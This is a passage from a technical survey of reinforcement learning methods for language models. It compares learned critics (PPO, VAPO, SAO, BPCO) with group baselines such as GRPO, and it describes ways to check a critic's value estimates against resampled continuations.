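Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *VAPO* that critics have a higher performance ceiling than group baselines if developers can train them well. The ByteDance group trained the open base model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts. Ordinary PPO scored 5 percent. Its critic failed to learn, and the policy began giving answers without reasoning. Their method, VAPO, makes seven changes to PPO and scored 60 percent. On the same base model, DeepSeek's GRPO run had scored 47 percent and DAPO 50 percent.

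Three of the seven changes concern the critic. Before changing the policy at all, VAPO trains the critic for 50 steps on the rewards of answers from a fixed policy. During the main run, it fits the critic to observed rewards (λ = 1) but still computes the policy's advantages with bootstrapping. For those advantages, λ depends on the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

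With VAPO's setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. The weighted sum in GAE therefore covers roughly the next 5 percent of the answer, regardless of its length.

Yue and colleagues removed the changes one at a time. The score fell from 60 to 11 without the critic's pretraining, to 33 when the critic also learned from its own predictions, and to 45 with a fixed λ. Most of PPO's poor performance therefore came from how the critic was initialized and what it learned from.

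The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that critics are better. VAPO adds a loss that directly imitates correct answers, which it did not take from DAPO. Without that loss it scored 54, so the critic's own contribution may be closer to four points. VAPO also kept sampling in groups, with 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Switching to single answers to 8,192 prompts lowered the score by five points. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. The drop fits poorly with Choi and colleagues' finding that one answer per prompt gives the least noisy update, though that finding concerns a single update and VAPO's score comes after thousands.

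### Training on one attempt per prompt

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to avoid groups. Its method, SAO, is asynchronous, meaning that some machines generate attempts while others update the policy. Each attempt goes into training as soon as it finishes. Under GRPO, it would have to wait for the rest of its group while the policy moved further from the version that generated it.

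SAO needs an accurate critic because it has no group to use instead. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large set of attempts, then update it twice for every policy update so it keeps up with the policy. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which carry information between tokens, after finding that most of the instability came from those layers.

The transcript of an agent contains text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a program it ran. SAO skips over this text when it computes advantages. If $a_{i,N}$ is the last token of one action and $a_{i+1,0}$ the first token of the next, the change in the critic's prediction is

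$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,N}).$$

The formula leaves out only the critic's predictions at tokens inside the program's output. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the environment, but it does so only in part. The output is in the prefix by the time the next action begins, so a good or bad result in it still changes $V(a_{i+1,0})$.

SAO and GRPO were each used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open reasoning model, with batches of 128 attempts. SAO's batches had 128 prompts with one attempt each, and GRPO's had 16 prompts with eight attempts each. SAO beat an improved version of GRPO by about four points on each of four mathematics benchmarks that allowed Python (97.3 against 93.5 on the 2025 AIME, for example). On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8 percent and GRPO scored 27.0. The two methods performed similarly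 for about the first 400 steps and then diverged.

A larger gain came from SAO's clipping rule, which doesn't involve the critic. The rule ignores any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction since the policy generated it. Adding it to GRPO raised the AIME score from 84.2 to 93.5, because plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. VAPO's method without the rule collapsed after about 90. In asynchronous training, the choice of clipping rule can therefore matter more than the choice of baseline.

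Hou and colleagues also replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards. The model then scored 79.8 on AIME, slightly below its 80.4 before reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle how SAO compares with Xu and Ding's tracker, which improves on such an average by giving old results less weight as the policy changes. In a second test, the reward switched during training from favoring one writing style to favoring another. The critic adapted faster than an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

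SAO also helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so critics are in use at large scale. But all the comparisons with GRPO use the 30-billion-parameter model, and each reported average comes from repeated evaluations of a single training run.

### Noise and direction in the update

VAPO and SAO were each compared with competing methods at a single batch size, 512 attempts per update for VAPO and 128 for SAO. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in a study of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective, so the methods differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

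Their explanation starts from the direction of the update. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the expected reward and $\hat g_B$ an estimate from $B$ attempts. Modern optimizers largely ignore the length of this estimate, so the useful measure is the cosine of the angle between it and $g$, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Wei and colleagues approximate its average as

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

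The alignment $c$ is the cosine after averaging over infinitely many attempts. It falls below 1 when a biased critic turns the average update away from the correct direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one attempt, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. Larger batches reduce $\nu/B$ but do not change $c$.

Some made-up numbers show how the ranking can change.

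| Source of advantages | $c$ | $\nu$ | Cosine at $B$ = 100 | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group mean | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Critic, heavy bootstrapping | 0.80 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Critic, light bootstrapping | 0.98 | 1,200 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The heavily bootstrapped critic is clearly best with 100 attempts and clearly worst with 10,000. Setting two of the cosines equal gives the batch size at which the group mean overtakes a critic. With $q = (c_{\text{critic}}/c_{\text{group}})^2$, it is

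$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{group}} - \nu_{\text{critic}}}{1 - q}.$$

In the example, the crossover batch size is about 2,700 for the heavily bootstrapped critic and about 18,000 for the other. As the critic's alignment approaches that of the group mean, the denominator approaches zero, so the crossover grows larger than any batch a developer could practically use.

Longer tasks raise the noise. Write $X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the gradient at step $t$. Given everything before that step, $X_t$ averages zero, by the same argument that makes baselines harmless. The products of different steps therefore also average zero, and over $H$ steps

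$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t\right\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \le CH,$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on the size of a single term. A reward between 0 and 1 multiplies the whole sum and can't make it larger, so the variance of an update without a baseline is at most $CH$. This limit allows noise to grow in proportion to the length of the task but doesn't prove that it will.

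Wei and colleagues measured how GRPO's noise scale grows with task length in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a two-legged figure run). Lengthening the tasks 40-fold, from 5 steps to 200, raised the noise scale 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. They also estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts per checkpoint and compared it with estimates from smaller batches. The cosine formula was off by a median of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

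### Where PPO led and where GRPO caught up

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For the longer task, they trained Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent, which types commands into a computer for up to 64 turns and earns its reward from hidden tests. GRPO normally used 16 attempts per prompt, and PPO used one.

PPO used VAPO's rule for λ with three settings of $\alpha$. In a long answer, the observed reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage. This weight is 0.005 percent at $\alpha = 0.1$, 14 percent at 0.5 and 51 percent at 1.5, so PPO relies more on the critic when $\alpha$ is smaller. The table gives average test scores in percent.

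| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
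| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points with four attempts per update and by 1.9 with 16. From 1,024 attempts on, GRPO tied with PPO's two lighter settings and beat the heaviest. In the terminal task, PPO's lead reached 5.9 points at 512 attempts and was gone at 2,048.

Results on the control tasks are similar and come from many more runs. At the largest batches, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. In Pendulum with $\alpha = 0.1$, GRPO needed much larger batches to take the lead as the task got longer: 4 for 5 steps, 256 for 25 steps, and 65,536 for 200 steps. In the 200-step version of HalfCheetah, PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the largest batch.

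VAPO's success is a little surprising given these figures. Its $\alpha$ of 0.05 means heavier bootstrapping than Wei and colleagues tried, and their results would suggest that a critic has at best a small advantage over GRPO at 512 attempts per update. VAPO's answers were longer, which should favour the critic, and several of its other changes could also have contributed. SAO, with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 128 attempts per update, fits the pattern well.

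It is less clear how much of a critic's benefit comes from assigning credit to individual steps. In the control tasks, PPO with the critic used only as a baseline scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$. But Hou and colleagues found that SAO with a value for every token scored 89.8 on the AIME after 400 training steps, against 87.3 and 85.8 for two versions with one value for each turn of the conversation.

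### Counting the GPU-hours

The strongest evidence for training a critic in Wei and colleagues' study comes from the terminal agents. PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8 after an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with 512 attempts per update scored 32.9 after an estimated 342 GPU-hours.

The 91 hours leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 more. The study excludes that time because all its PPO runs shared one pretrained critic. A developer planning a single run would have to include it, making the comparison 141 hours for PPO against 342 for GRPO. PPO also used 41,600 attempts, 16,000 of them in pretraining, while GRPO used 102,400. Even with pretraining included, PPO with a critic took less than half as many hours and attempts as GRPO.

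At 2,048 attempts per update, runs with and without a critic scored the same, so the critic only added computation. A critic also gave no benefit in mathematics, where GRPO, which doesn't train one, had the highest average score with 1,024 attempts per update and used less computation than any run with larger batches.

These critics received information that most critics wouldn't have: the correct answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state in the terminal task. The policy did not receive this information, and the baseline remains valid because the information doesn't depend on the policy's next token. Wei and colleagues tested its effect in mathematics by training critics without it. By the last token of an answer, the informed critic accounted for 97 percent of the variance in rewards and the ordinary critic for 53 percent. Despite this gap in accuracy,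 the resulting policies differed by no more than 0.3 points on the test average. They did not repeat the test for terminal agents, where the savings were largest.

The terminal results also come from one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues report standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points on the average score, but these measure only the variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so a second training run could differ by more. Both language models were small, with three and four billion parameters, and every run had a fixed number of updates. The gradient measurements that support the explanation come only from the control tasks.

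Group size may matter as well. Each GRPO update used 128 attempts in groups of 16, so it covered eight terminal tasks, while each PPO update covered 128. Some of PPO's lead could therefore come from more varied tasks. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's cosine with groups of 16 was within 0.02 of its value at the best group size, which suggests a small effect there, but they did not measure the effect for terminal agents.

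### Evidence from older control tasks

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, had already compared the methods in five standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting and a million simulated steps per run. PPO with a critic clearly beat GRPO and every other baseline without one in four of the five. The exception was CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole. PPO often reached the maximum score there and then got worse, which the paper puts down to excessive updates and a lack of tuning.

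In HalfCheetah, no method without a critic learned anything useful when it counted all future rewards equally. GRPO did best there with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks that never ends early. In the other four, a failed attempt can end sooner than a successful one, or the reverse, and this difference in length separates good attempts from bad even when every step receives the same advantage.

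The comparison disadvantaged GRPO more than a language-model comparison would. GRPO's groups contained episodes from different starting states, so the group mean did not estimate the value of any one state. This may explain why groups of eight did better than larger ones. PPO could also update after every 128 steps, while the other methods could update only after whole episodes.

Like Wei and colleagues, De Oliveira and colleagues found that critics help more in long tasks than in short ones. But De Oliveira and colleagues found bootstrapping essential in HalfCheetah, while Wei and colleagues could remove it there with almost no loss in performance. This is most likely because De Oliveira and colleagues used the standard HalfCheetah, which gives a reward at every step, whereas Wei and colleagues withheld all reward until the end. Training language models with verifiable rewards is closer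 to Wei and colleagues' setup.

### A short decision guide

- For short answers that are cheap to generate, use a group baseline with a large batch. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, about 1,000 answers per update were enough to make the critic unnecessary.
- For long agent tasks with no more than a few hundred attempts per update, try a critic, and include its pretraining when comparing costs. The batch size at which it stops helping will depend on the task, so a small trial of both methods is worth more than a figure from another model.
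- If each prompt allows only one attempt, use a critic or another value estimate that doesn't need a group.
- A critic for long answers should start with pretraining on sampled attempts and learn from observed rewards. Bootstrap lightly, and don't leave λ at 0.95.
- If anyone will want to read value estimates later, save the critic's weights. These comparisons score a critic only by the policy it helps to train, so they give it no credit for this use. A critic that relied on reference answers or hidden tests will be of little use on new problems, where nobody has them.

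## Checking a trained critic against resampled answers

In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, critics that differed greatly in accuracy trained almost equally good policies. The policy's test scores are therefore a poor guide to the critic's accuracy. When the reward is verifiable, researchers can check the critic more directly by having the policy finish each prefix many times and comparing the success rate with the critic's prediction.

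### Resampling from the middle of an answer

The check needs a policy and its critic, both saved at the same point in training.

1. The policy answers a set of prompts, ideally including some that neither network trained on.
2. The researcher cuts each answer into steps. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, cut solutions to competition problems at line breaks and punctuation marks but kept formulas whole. They split steps of more than 100 characters again, for example at an equals sign.
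3. For each cut, the software feeds the prompt and the answer up to that point back into the policy and samples $K$ continuations.
4. The checker scores the continuations. Their average reward is the resampled value of the prefix, which the researcher compares with the critic's output at the same point.

The continuations have to use the same sampling settings as training, because value depends on those settings. Temperature, for example, controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained at a temperature of 0.6 but measured final test scores at 0.35. A critic trained on answers sampled at 0.6 predicts the success rate at that temperature, so resampling at 0.35 could make a perfect critic look wrong. The limit on answer length also has to match, because an answer that is cut off usually fails.

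### How many continuations are enough

With $K$ continuations and a true value of $V$, the standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, the same formula as for a group mean.

| True value | 9 continuations | 64 continuations | 256 continuations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 0.98 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

Comparing two steps takes more samples than judging one, because both estimates contribute error. The difference between two resampled values near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.044 even with 256 continuations each, so a step that raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55 is hard to tell from one that changes nothing.

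A researcher who only wants the critic's average error can manage with far fewer. If $c$ is the critic's output and $\hat V$ the resampled value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\hat V)^2\right] = (c-V)^2 + \frac{V(1-V)}{K}.$$

The last term is sampling noise, and $\hat V(1-\hat V)/(K-1)$ estimates it without bias. Subtracting that estimate leaves the critic's squared error. Over thousands of prefixes, this works with as few as two continuations per prefix, but the result for any single prefix is unreliable.

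The amount of text to generate rises quickly with the length of the answer. Cutting an answer into $n$ equal steps requires $Kn$ continuations, which are on average about half as long as the answer. With nine continuations per cut, checking a ten-step answer means generating about 45 times as much text as the answer contains. For a 10,000-token answer cut every 50 tokens, this rises to about 900 times. Long reasoning answers therefore need coarser cuts or a sample of the possible cuts.

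### Whether re-fed text restores the original state

The procedure assumes that feeding a prefix back into the model restores the state it was in when it first generated that prefix. This is true in principle, because the next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens so far. In practice, the probabilities can differ because computers round when they add numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the other requests the machine is handling, and with whether the model is processing existing text or generating it.

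Zhang (2026), in the credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, therefore distinguishes re-feeding text from resuming the exact decoder state, which is the intermediate results the software kept in memory while the model was writing. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the difference on grade-school maths problems, using tokens where the model's top two choices were close. The test compared the success rate of four continuations from the chosen token with that of four from the runner-up. Matteson ran it three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming the decoder state and once by re-feeding the text.

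In the main configuration, the two resumed passes disagreed in 15 percent of cases about whether a token helped, hurt or made no difference. Resumed and re-fed passes disagreed in 34 percent. Both figures exclude tokens that made no difference in any pass. Across six configurations, including one with a model trained by GRPO, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

These figures make the procedure look worse than it is. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and only 4 percent of the re-fed estimates in the main configuration switched between helpful and harmful. The average shift was −0.011, with a 95 percent interval from −0.029 to +0.006, so Matteson found no clear bias. A tiny rounding difference can change one sampled token and therefore the rest of the continuation. This is much like drawing a new sample, and the error bars above already assume independent draws.

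Re-feeding is therefore adequate for comparing a critic with averages over many continuations. It is less suitable for identifying individual decisive tokens from four continuations each, though even the two resumed passes did not select identical sets. Studies that need exact repeats can use batch-invariant kernels, which are routines that always add numbers in the same order. Matteson found that switching to them made all three passes identical.

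Agents pose a more serious problem because re-feeding a transcript does not repeat the agent's actions. If an agent deleted a file in its fifth turn, the file is not deleted again before the continuations start, so their average reward estimates the value of the wrong state. Zhang points out that restoring the decoder does not fix this and that the researcher needs a saved copy of the environment. Without one, the researcher may be unable to tell from the records whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang constructs two cases with identical text, actions and rewards in which the same action has opposite effects.

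### Critics that could not pick the better step

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the procedure to check critics from PPO runs they had tuned extensively. They trained two open models for mathematics, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems (MATH) and on grade-school problems (GSM8K). They took the average of 256 continuations at each step as the ground truth. The results below are for the 7B model on MATH.

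A critic's output counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the ground truth. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to about 65 percent. Sampling noise explains some of the shortfall, since at a true value of 0.5 even a perfect critic would land within 0.05 of a 256-sample average only about 88 percent of the time. But the critic also made large errors, often giving high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to good ones.

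Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. Picking at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly towards the end.

Near-ties don't explain this result. Resampled values did consistently well on the same test, so it must have contained differences large enough to detect, even though most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success and 256 continuations cannot separate values that are 0.02 apart.

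The critic's error also grew from the beginning of an answer to the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but must generalize for later steps, which vary more. A critic that responded only to the prompt would show the same pattern. If it always output 0.375 for a prompt with that success rate, its error would be zero at the start, but its average absolute error would be 0.47 by the end, when every answer is either right or wrong. The error of resampled values shrinks over the answer, because the outcome is usually close to settled late in an answer and the continuations mostly agree.

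To find out what better values would be worth, the same researchers trained policies without a critic, using nine continuations at each step to estimate value. This method, also called VinePPO, gives every token in a step the advantage

$$\hat A = \hat V(\text{after the step}) - \hat V(\text{before the step}),$$

with the final reward taking the place of the later value at the last step. The extra continuations serve only to estimate value, and the policy does not train on them. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and the gap was wider on the harder problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

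With the 7B model, a VinePPO update took 583 seconds and a PPO update took 312, but VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer updates to match PPO's best score, so it got there about 1.5 times faster. For the 1.1B model, the paper reports that VinePPO needed nine times fewer updates and was three times faster overall, but the average times per update (380 seconds for VinePPO and 80 for PPO) imply that it was closer to 1.9 times faster. Raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine improved the 1.1B model's accuracy each time, and nine also gave the fastest progress in real time.

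The PPO and VinePPO runs differed in how they used values as well as in how they estimated them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues describe value estimation as the only difference and attribute the improvement to it. The PPO runs had λ = 1, where a poor critic adds noise but no bias. VinePPO subtracts each step's value from the next step's, as PPO does at λ = 0. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of having accurate values and using them to judge each step. A more accurate baseline alone might have helped less. The answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, which kept the computation for resampling manageable.

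### How a critic can explain the variance and still not rank steps

The critics had looked healthy by a standard measure. Explained variance compares a critic's squared error with the spread of the values it is supposed to predict:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum (v - c)^2}{\sum (v - \bar v)^2},$$

where $v$ is the resampled value of a prefix, $c$ the critic's output and $\bar v$ the average of all the resampled values. A critic that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as evidence that they were well trained.

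A critic can score this high without telling one step from another. Suppose the policy succeeds 98 percent of the time on half the prompts and 2 percent of the time on the other half. The critic outputs 0.98 or 0.02 according to the prompt, whatever the policy goes on to write. Final rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the critic's mean squared error in predicting them is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. It therefore explains

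$$1 - \frac{0.0196}{0.25} = 92\%$$

of the variance. Measured against the true values of prefixes, its score would be at least as high, because those values vary less around the prompt's success rate than the final rewards do. Yet for five possible next steps, it outputs the same number five times.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The same kind of critic would explain 64 percent of the variance in final rewards if the prompts had success rates of 90 and 10 percent, but none if every prompt had a success rate of 50 percent. Counting the critic's outputs that fall within 0.05 of the truth has a similar weakness. In the 98-and-2 example, the critic would be within 0.05 for 98 percent of finished answers, because nearly all answers have a value of 1 on the easy prompts and 0 on the hard ones.

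Anyone interested in steps would get a better measure by subtracting each prompt's average from both the critic's outputs and the resampled values before computing explained variance. The critic in the example would then score zero.

Explained variance also depends on the target against which the critic is checked. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) show in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that it can be misleading when that target is the one used to train the critic. With λ = 0.99, the training target includes the critic's earlier predictions, which the updated critic can easily match. In their runs, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Using final rewards as the target avoids this circularity, but even a perfect critic then usually scores below 1, because it can't predict, for example, how an answer will turn out at the start of a prompt with a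 value of 0.5. Resampled values remove most of that randomness from the comparison but require generating extra continuations.

### Two faults in critics for long answers

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies a more drastic failure. The ByteDance group, which later developed VAPO, trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. Answers became much shorter soon after training began, and test scores fell. The paper attributes the failure to the network used to initialize the critic and to the critic's training target.

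Developers often start a critic from a copy of a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But a reward model is trained to score only finished answers. Yuan and colleagues found that it gave lower scores to earlier prefixes, apparently because they were less complete. A critic copied from it therefore predicts higher values as the answer gets longer, even if the policy's chances of success have not changed. PPO treats each rise as a sign that the last token was good.

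Some made-up numbers show how much harm this can do. Let the critic's output climb by 0.001 per token, from 0 at the start of a 1,000-token answer to 1 at the end. The answer is wrong and gets a reward of −1, as it would on Yuan and colleagues' scale. At λ = 0.95, a token with $n$ tokens after it has an advantage of about

$$0.02\,(1 - 0.95^n) - 2 \times 0.95^n.$$

The first term adds up the spurious rises, and the second is the drop from 1 to −1 when the reward arrives. The sum is positive whenever $n$ is greater than about 90, so PPO would make roughly the first 900 tokens of this wrong answer more likely. Most of those tokens would get almost exactly the +0.02 advantage they would have had in a correct answer.

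Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had higher advantages, and argue that this pushed the policy towards short answers. The link to length is partly conjecture, but answer lengths no longer collapsed when they pretrained the critic on the policy's answers.

At λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens, and this weakens the critic's training as well as the policy's. The table gives the reward's share in the critic's target, which for λ below 1 also contains the critic's own later predictions:

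| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 1 |

The reward can still influence early predictions in stages. As the critic improves near the end of the answer, its predictions there become better targets for earlier prefixes. But at λ = 0.95 each stage reaches back only about 20 tokens, and any error in later predictions spreads to earlier ones.

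Neither fault accounts for Kazemnejad and colleagues' results. They used an answer checker, so the critics had no reward model to copy, and they trained the critics on observed rewards with λ = 1. The critics still faced a more basic difficulty, because a critic normally gets only one outcome for each step. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two steps with values near 0.5 would take about 800 outcomes for each step, if the difference has to be twice its standard error.

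The critic's target also changes with the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) avoids this by training critics to predict a fixed value function.

### Which repairs made critics more accurate

VC-PPO, from Yuan and colleagues, already included two of the fixes in VAPO. It pretrains the critic, and it uses separate λ settings for the critic's target (λ = 1) and the policy's advantages. In tests with a context of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent on the AIME, GRPO 35.8 percent and VC-PPO 41.9 percent.

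The evidence that the critic became more accurate is weaker. During pretraining its loss fell sharply and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are advantageous. But the loss would also fall if the critic were only learning which prompts are hard. More pretraining didn't always help the policy. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop at 150.

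The separate λ settings may have helped the policy without improving the critic. VC-PPO scored 29.4 without them. That run's AIME and science scores match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it probably used the same settings. If so, the critic was trained the same way with and without the separate settings, and the 12.5 points they added came from less noisy advantages for the policy.

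*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) replaces one large critic with the average of two small ones. Averaging helps only if the critics make different errors. If each has error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the average has error variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, which is no improvement when $\rho$ is 1. Two critics that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same answers turned out nearly identical. The method therefore trains both critics on every prompt but gives each a different share of the answers.

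A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters failed to guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but two succeeded. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the policy scored about three points higher than with GRPO, and the method used about 20 percent less peak memory than PPO with a full-sized critic. The method needs several answers per prompt (32 worked well), and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to have a critic.

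Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues show that their critics disagreed more after the split and gave higher values to steps that another model had labelled as useful kinds of reasoning. Neither result measures how close the values were to the policy's success rate. Two critics that responded only to the prompt could agree perfectly and both be wrong about every step. The disagreement was still useful for training. In a test that reused each answer four times, the score rose by about six points when training left out the 20 percent of tokens on which the critics agreed most.

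Qi and colleagues offer more direct evidence of improved accuracy. An ordinary value head can output any number, and theirs often predicted values below 0 or above 1 for a reward that was always 0 or 1. Their method, BPCO, passes the output through a function that keeps it within the range of possible rewards. It also trains the critic on final rewards and does not rescale the policy's advantages. Many PPO implementations rescale them in every batch, which magnifies small errors once the policy has little left to learn.

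BPCO was compared with an older recipe whose critic already had VC-PPO's unbiased target and VAPO's length-dependent λ. On 40,300 mathematics problems, BPCO's critic explained more of the variance in final rewards throughout training, and its policy performed better. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older recipe stopped improving on the AIME within 100 steps, while BPCO kept improving and finished ahead of a group baseline with 16 answers per prompt. On the base version of the same model, BPCO and the group baseline performed about equally.

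Keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible values rules out predictions that must be wrong. *Start Classifying* (2026) also treats value prediction as a classification problem. The rise in explained variance is harder to interpret because BPCO and the older recipe produced policies with different success rates on the prompts, and that difference alone can change explained variance.

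Like Wei and colleagues, Qi and colleagues also gave the critic the reference answer but withheld it from the policy. For a problem with one correct answer, the prompt already determines that answer, so the true value of a prefix stays the same. The critic simply no longer has to solve the problem to judge the attempt. Explained variance rose in every setting they tried, but the effect on the policy varied:

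- On the 40,300 problems, training was faster and AIME scores were higher.
- On a set of only 1,460 problems, AIME scores rose faster but also began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting.
- On open-ended questions, where the critic received the grading rubric instead, the policy did no better.

A reference answer helps a critic most at the end of a solution, where the critic only has to compare it with the solution's result. Earlier, it may help only if an intermediate result already suggests whether the solution will reach that answer. Qi and colleagues report explained variance over all prefixes together. Comparing their critics with resampled values at each step would show how early in a solution the reference answer starts to help.

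## Working out what a trained critic recorded about the goal

A critic that can't rank individual steps may still contain information about what its training rewarded. The way developers built the critic determines how much of that information is found only there. In training from human feedback, nearly all of it came from other networks, some of which are still available.

### How developers built the human-feedback critic

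Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of training in unusual detail in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained a model to imitate summaries written by people. A copy of that model, with a new output layer, became the reward model after training on human comparisons of summaries. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, and the policy started as a copy of the imitating model, so the two were separate networks that both derived from the imitating model. InstructGPT's critic and its largest policy also could not have shared layers, because the critic had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

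The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its layers already respond to features people like or dislike in a summary. But its outputs partway through a summary are meaningless at first, because the reward model's training used only the output at the final token. For one summary in the paper, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth and 0.65 at the last, and only the 0.65 is a score. Huang and colleagues found that outputs before the final token were almost always negative.

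Yuan and colleagues blamed this mismatch for the collapse of long answers. Huang and colleagues still favour starting the critic from the reward model, because it can improve the policy's first updates. Text length may explain the difference. The summaries Huang and colleagues used had at most 53 tokens, and at that length, with λ = 0.95, the final reward still has a weight of about 7 percent in the first token's target.

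Training then gives the critic's outputs a meaning. At each token, the policy pays a penalty for drifting from the imitating model, and at the last token it also receives the reward model's score. If $\pi_0$ is the imitating model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the critic learns to predict

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{k \ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}\right],$$

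averaged over the endings that the policy would write from $s_t$. The sum covers only the tokens still to come, and its average is never negative, so the penalty can only pull the value below the expected score.

The penalty can be large. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. In two runs with the smallest model, the sum reached about 50 and 85 per summary, which lowers the value of the prompt by 2.5 and 4.25 points. For comparison, the reward model gave a finished example summary in the paper a score of 4.5.

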